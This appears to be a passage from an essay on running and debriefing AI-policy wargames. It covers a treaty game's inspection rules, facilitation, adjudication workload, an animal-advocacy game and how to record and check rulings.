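| | Fresh-chance rule | Hidden-site rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection in the first turn | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of detection within four turns | 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% | 30% |
| Average value of cheating | 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52 | 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40 |
| What a calculating team does | Complies | Cheats |
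| The treaty | Survives | Fails |

The same players, with the same goals and expert estimate, would keep the treaty under one rule and break it under the other. The reported result also depends on how organisers define survival. If both governments cheat under the hidden-site rule, there is a 49% chance that inspectors catch neither. Organisers who counted only formal withdrawals would report that the treaty survived in about half of the games, although neither government was obeying it.

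Playing the game more often can't show which rule is right, though specialists in arms inspections might know. With these values, a 16% chance per turn is enough to deter cheating under the fresh-chance rule, while the hidden-site rule requires a 50% chance of finding the site at the start. If the hidden-site rule is more realistic, the right to inspect undeclared sites may be more useful to a negotiator than frequent visits to declared ones.

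The players can contribute more on how governments respond to doubtful evidence. Suppose inspectors wrongly report a violation 5% of the time, for each country on each turn. If two governments both comply for six turns, there is a 46% chance that at least one is falsely accused. The accused government may be unable to prove its innocence without revealing military secrets, and the other government has to decide whether to wait. A die roll determines whether the accusation happens, but the players choose how to respond. Organisers can play half of the games with each detection rule. If treaties keep collapsing after false alarms in both halves, that finding doesn't depend on which rule is right.

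### Briefing the players and ruling on their ideas

In *A Systemic-Constructivist Approach to the Facilitation and Debriefing of Simulations and Games* (2010), Kriz points out that players arrive with different ideas of what they are supposed to do. One wants to win no matter what, while another wants to solve the problem rationally or behave professionally. The facilitator can't fully control these expectations, but can reduce the confusion by explaining the purpose of the game at the start. The briefing for an AI game should tell players whether to do what their government would do or what they think it should do. The American player in Intelligence Rising who kept switching between the two made that team's decisions hard to interpret.

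Kriz also advises facilitators who left a rule out of the briefing not to introduce it during play if they can manage without it. In the treaty game, a facilitator who mentions in the fourth turn that governments can nationalise companies is effectively suggesting that they do so.

In a team of three, one player can easily end up making all the decisions, though quieter players often have relevant knowledge. One remedy is to give each player a separate job. The megagame essay suggests that a company's chief executive should allocate its resources, while one colleague trains the models and another deals with other companies. The facilitator could also ask everyone to write down a preferred move before the team talks. This brings out the quiet players' ideas and lets observers see how much changed during the discussion.

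Players can also lose interest while they wait for the controllers to work out results. In *The Data Collection and Management Plan*, the Naval Postgraduate School tells designers to plan what players will do during this time. Players could write down what they expect to happen, and the organisers could then compare these predictions with the ruling.

In a game with free-form actions, a team will eventually do something that no rule covers. In AGIxAnimals, for example, a frustrated donor tried to assassinate the US president. A fixed procedure can handle such actions. The facilitator asks what the team wants to achieve and how, hears objections from those affected, describes the best, worst and most likely results, states the odds and rolls the dice. This takes a few minutes and lets players correct a misunderstanding before it changes the game.

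The Ministry of Defence wants adjudicators to use a light touch, so that they don't become the dominant player. It also warns against moderating results towards the average, because this can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. For example, a facilitator in the treaty game might find a false alarm in the first turn too disruptive and tone it down to a rumour. If this happened in several games, treaties would look more robust than they are.

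Facilitators can steer players in much subtler ways than by making a biased ruling. Asking "Do you retaliate?" instead of "What do you do?", for example, suggests retaliation to the player. Kriz describes good facilitation as "active inactivity", in which the facilitator watches closely but intervenes only when play needs it. This is hard for people who know the subject well and have a view about how the story should go, such as the facilitator of the game Adler played, who came from the team behind AI 2027.

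### How much one facilitator can handle

If 40 people form 13 teams and each team takes one action a round, a game master who spends two minutes on each ruling needs 26 minutes a round. The Endgame fitted three rounds into 90 minutes, or about 30 minutes each, which would leave four minutes a round for everything else. The game master therefore has to rule faster, ignore some actions or let players settle outcomes themselves.

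Extra facilitators can share the work, though they may rule differently on similar actions. Common actions, such as hiring researchers or buying chips, can have fixed prices so that they need no ruling. The megagame essay also borrows an idea from *Watch the Skies!*, a megagame in which one player runs the world's news network, interviews the others and writes hourly bulletins. This gives a player an interesting job and spares the organisers from announcing every event. A language model could draft rulings for a person to check, though it might have the same biases as models that referee on their own.

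One player estimated that The Endgame took an hour and a half and the AI Futures Project's exercise more than six hours, but thought they had "learned approximately as much" from each. If this is typical, organisers could run four short games, with different players and starting situations, in the time one long game takes. However, this is one person's impression, and nobody tested what the player had learned. Someone who has already played one game about AI may also understand the next one more quickly.

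Gruetzemacher found that Intelligence Rising couldn't be made much shorter, but he doesn't necessarily disagree, because the two games may teach different things. Ninety minutes is probably enough for players to feel how quickly a race can start and how little time there is to consult anyone. It is too short for them to sign the three-year treaty, hear a false alarm, negotiate and deal with the result. Organisers need the extra rounds if they care about such chains of decisions, but may not need them to introduce 40 executives to the subject.

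### What the animal advocates tested

Most AI games are about what governments and companies will do, but AGIxAnimals tested the strategies of a single movement. Sentient Futures, which organised the game, gave the 19 movement leaders roles that matched what they knew, including governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and the media.

The game began in January 2029. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates campaigned against it in several African regions, but the chicken was cheap and available, and consumers hardly responded. The US government banned cultivated meat in the first round, and some advocacy groups later lost their tax-exempt status. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for animal farming. The strike succeeded briefly, until American companies developed AGI after the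 second round and the government ordered the strikers fired.

The organisers concluded that conventional campaigns may not have time to work, and that advocates should build relationships with AI companies and prepare arguments about food security. In the game, someone had to decide how African consumers would react, so the failed campaign mainly shows what that person thought about prices and persuasion. Studies of earlier food campaigns would be a better guide to their reaction. The strike illustrates the sound general argument that workers lose their bargaining power once an employer can replace them, but the game can't show when that will happen. The loss of tax-exempt status is the most practical warning, because a charity can check now how long it could operate without the donations that depend on that status.

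The game also tested strategies less well than the organisers had intended. One participant said the animal organisations were "woefully underprepared" and doubted that anyone had worked out a strategy beforehand. The game therefore mostly tested how well experienced advocates improvise. In a stricter version, each organisation would bring its actual plan, and a notetaker would record when and why the players abandoned it.

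Another participant found it striking that both runs of the animal game ended with the United States and China heading for war and animal welfare pushed aside. But the organisers had adapted the game from an exercise about a race between those two countries, which may explain the ending. They now say they would make players direct more of their actions at animals. They could also start one run with the two governments on good terms, to test whether strategies fail for reasons other than the threat of war.

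### After play: the debrief

Debriefing has better evidence behind it than most parts of game design. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples, mostly from training simulations, with a total of 2,136 participants or teams. Those who debriefed did better afterwards by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this an improvement of about 25%, meaning that a typical person who debriefed would move from the middle of the comparison group to about its 75th percentile, not that they would produce a quarter more. Without three unusually large results, the effect falls to 0.54 standard deviations, which would move that person to about the 71st percentile.

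Debriefs with a facilitator had an average effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without, but only two samples clearly had no facilitator. The length of the debrief made no detectable difference. However, the average debrief in these studies lasted 18 minutes and usually dealt with a much narrower task than a four-hour AI game, so this finding doesn't show that ten minutes is enough after such a game.

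The measure of success matters even more, since the effect was almost twice as large when someone rated people's performance (1.07) as when the researchers measured it objectively (0.58). These studies tested only whether people performed a task better, so they don't show that a debrief helps people draw true conclusions about the world. For example, a team could get much better at Intelligence Rising by learning in the debrief to build up cyber power early, even if that strategy wouldn't work outside the game.

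Kriz divides a debrief into six questions, which the facilitator asks in this order:

1. How did you feel?
2. What happened?
3. How are the events in the game connected with reality?
4. What did you learn?
5. What would have happened if something had been different?
6. What will you do now?

The debrief starts with feelings so that players can calm down and leave their roles. Someone who has spent four hours defending China's interests, or has just started a nuclear war in the game, may otherwise keep defending what they did. The facilitator can mark the change by, for example, having everyone take off their name badges and use their own names again. At the start of the second stage, the facilitator may need to reveal secret roles and rules. Kriz also wants facilitators to let players draw their own conclusions, which is especially important when the facilitator designed the game to make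 a risk feel plausible.

Some researchers want players to reflect during the game as well as after it. Crookall (2023), in *Debriefing*, wants designers to build the debrief into a game from the start and consider pausing play for reflection. Schwägele, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *Design of an Impulse-Debriefing-Spiral for Simulation Game Facilitation*, also favour reflection throughout, but note that there is little evidence about which debriefing method works best. Whether to pause an AI game depends on its purpose. A pause after the first false alarm could help officials notice that they are overreacting, but the organisers would not learn what the team would have done without the pause.

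When players reconstruct the events, the organisers should ask what decided each turning point. The following list is an invented example from the treaty game.

| Turning point | What decided it | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors wrongly accuse China | A die | Would the treaty have survived without the alarm? |
| The Americans threaten to withdraw within five minutes | The players | What were they afraid of, and would real officials have had more time? |
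| China's denial arrives half a year later | A rule allowing one message per turn | Is any real channel between the governments that slow? |
| China starts a secret training run | The players, who knew the odds of detection | Would they have done it under the other detection rule? |

The third row reflects a rule of the game, which the organisers should change before the next run. The second could be a lesson about the world, but only if the players can explain their fear in a way that would also make sense to someone in government. The organisers should not summarise the whole run as "false alarms destroy treaties", because a faster message might have saved this treaty.

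Players can also wrongly conclude that nobody knows something because they don't know it themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington about a possible loss of control at an AI company, with ambiguous intelligence and signs that China might have discovered AGI. One participant concluded, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". That may be true, but the exercise can show only that the players knew of no plan. Officials could find out whether one exists by asking the relevant agencies.

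### What to write down

Before the game begins, each player and organiser writes down the probability that the treaty will survive and the most likely reason for it to fail. This is the easiest useful record to make. Without it, if the treaty collapses, many people will remember having expected that. The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub likewise has designers set out hypotheses or expectations before play. If ten of 12 players expected cheating to end the treaty and a false alarm ended it instead, the debrief should concentrate on the false alarm. If the organisers' predictions always come true, they should consider whether they are steering the game.

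Notetakers should have no other job during play and, if possible, should not have helped design the game. They can sit with the teams and record who first suggested each important idea, even if it was the facilitator. The Ministry of Defence also recommends a log in which all participants can enter lessons throughout the game, because they will have forgotten many by the end.

The facilitator should log every ruling, with the action, the odds, the reason for them and the result. Logging 20 rulings at 30 seconds each takes only ten minutes of a four-hour game. A reader who thinks that a 60% chance of nationalising a company was far too high can then see which later events depended on it. The log also lets the facilitator explain that ruling a year later instead of guessing.

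The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub separates unverified first impressions, such as what people say as they leave the room, from findings, which analysts have checked using a method chosen beforehand. It aims to give the sponsor preliminary findings within two or three days and a full report in two to four weeks. A small AI organisation may not have an analyst, but it can wait a few days and check its conclusions against the notes before publishing.

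When organisers publish a game's rules, outsiders can check whether the design made some results likely. Sentient Futures has released the materials for AGIxAnimals, so a sceptic could run it with a different scenario and see whether war still breaks out. The Institute for Security and Technology's article about its exercise doesn't explain how the organisers decided outcomes, so readers can't tell how much of the crisis depended on the players.

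The best way to check a facilitator's rulings is to compare them with another facilitator's. A second team could run the same game with similar players, but it takes less work to give that team the log of the first game, with the odds and results removed, and have it rule on each action based on the situation at that moment. The two teams might agree on 18 of 20 rulings and disagree only about whether China's attack on a data centre succeeded and whether Congress blocked a takeover. If those two rulings decided the ending, the high overall agreement means little. The second team should also include people with different expectations about AI, because two groups of colleagues who have read the same forecasts may agree on all 20 rulings and still be wrong.
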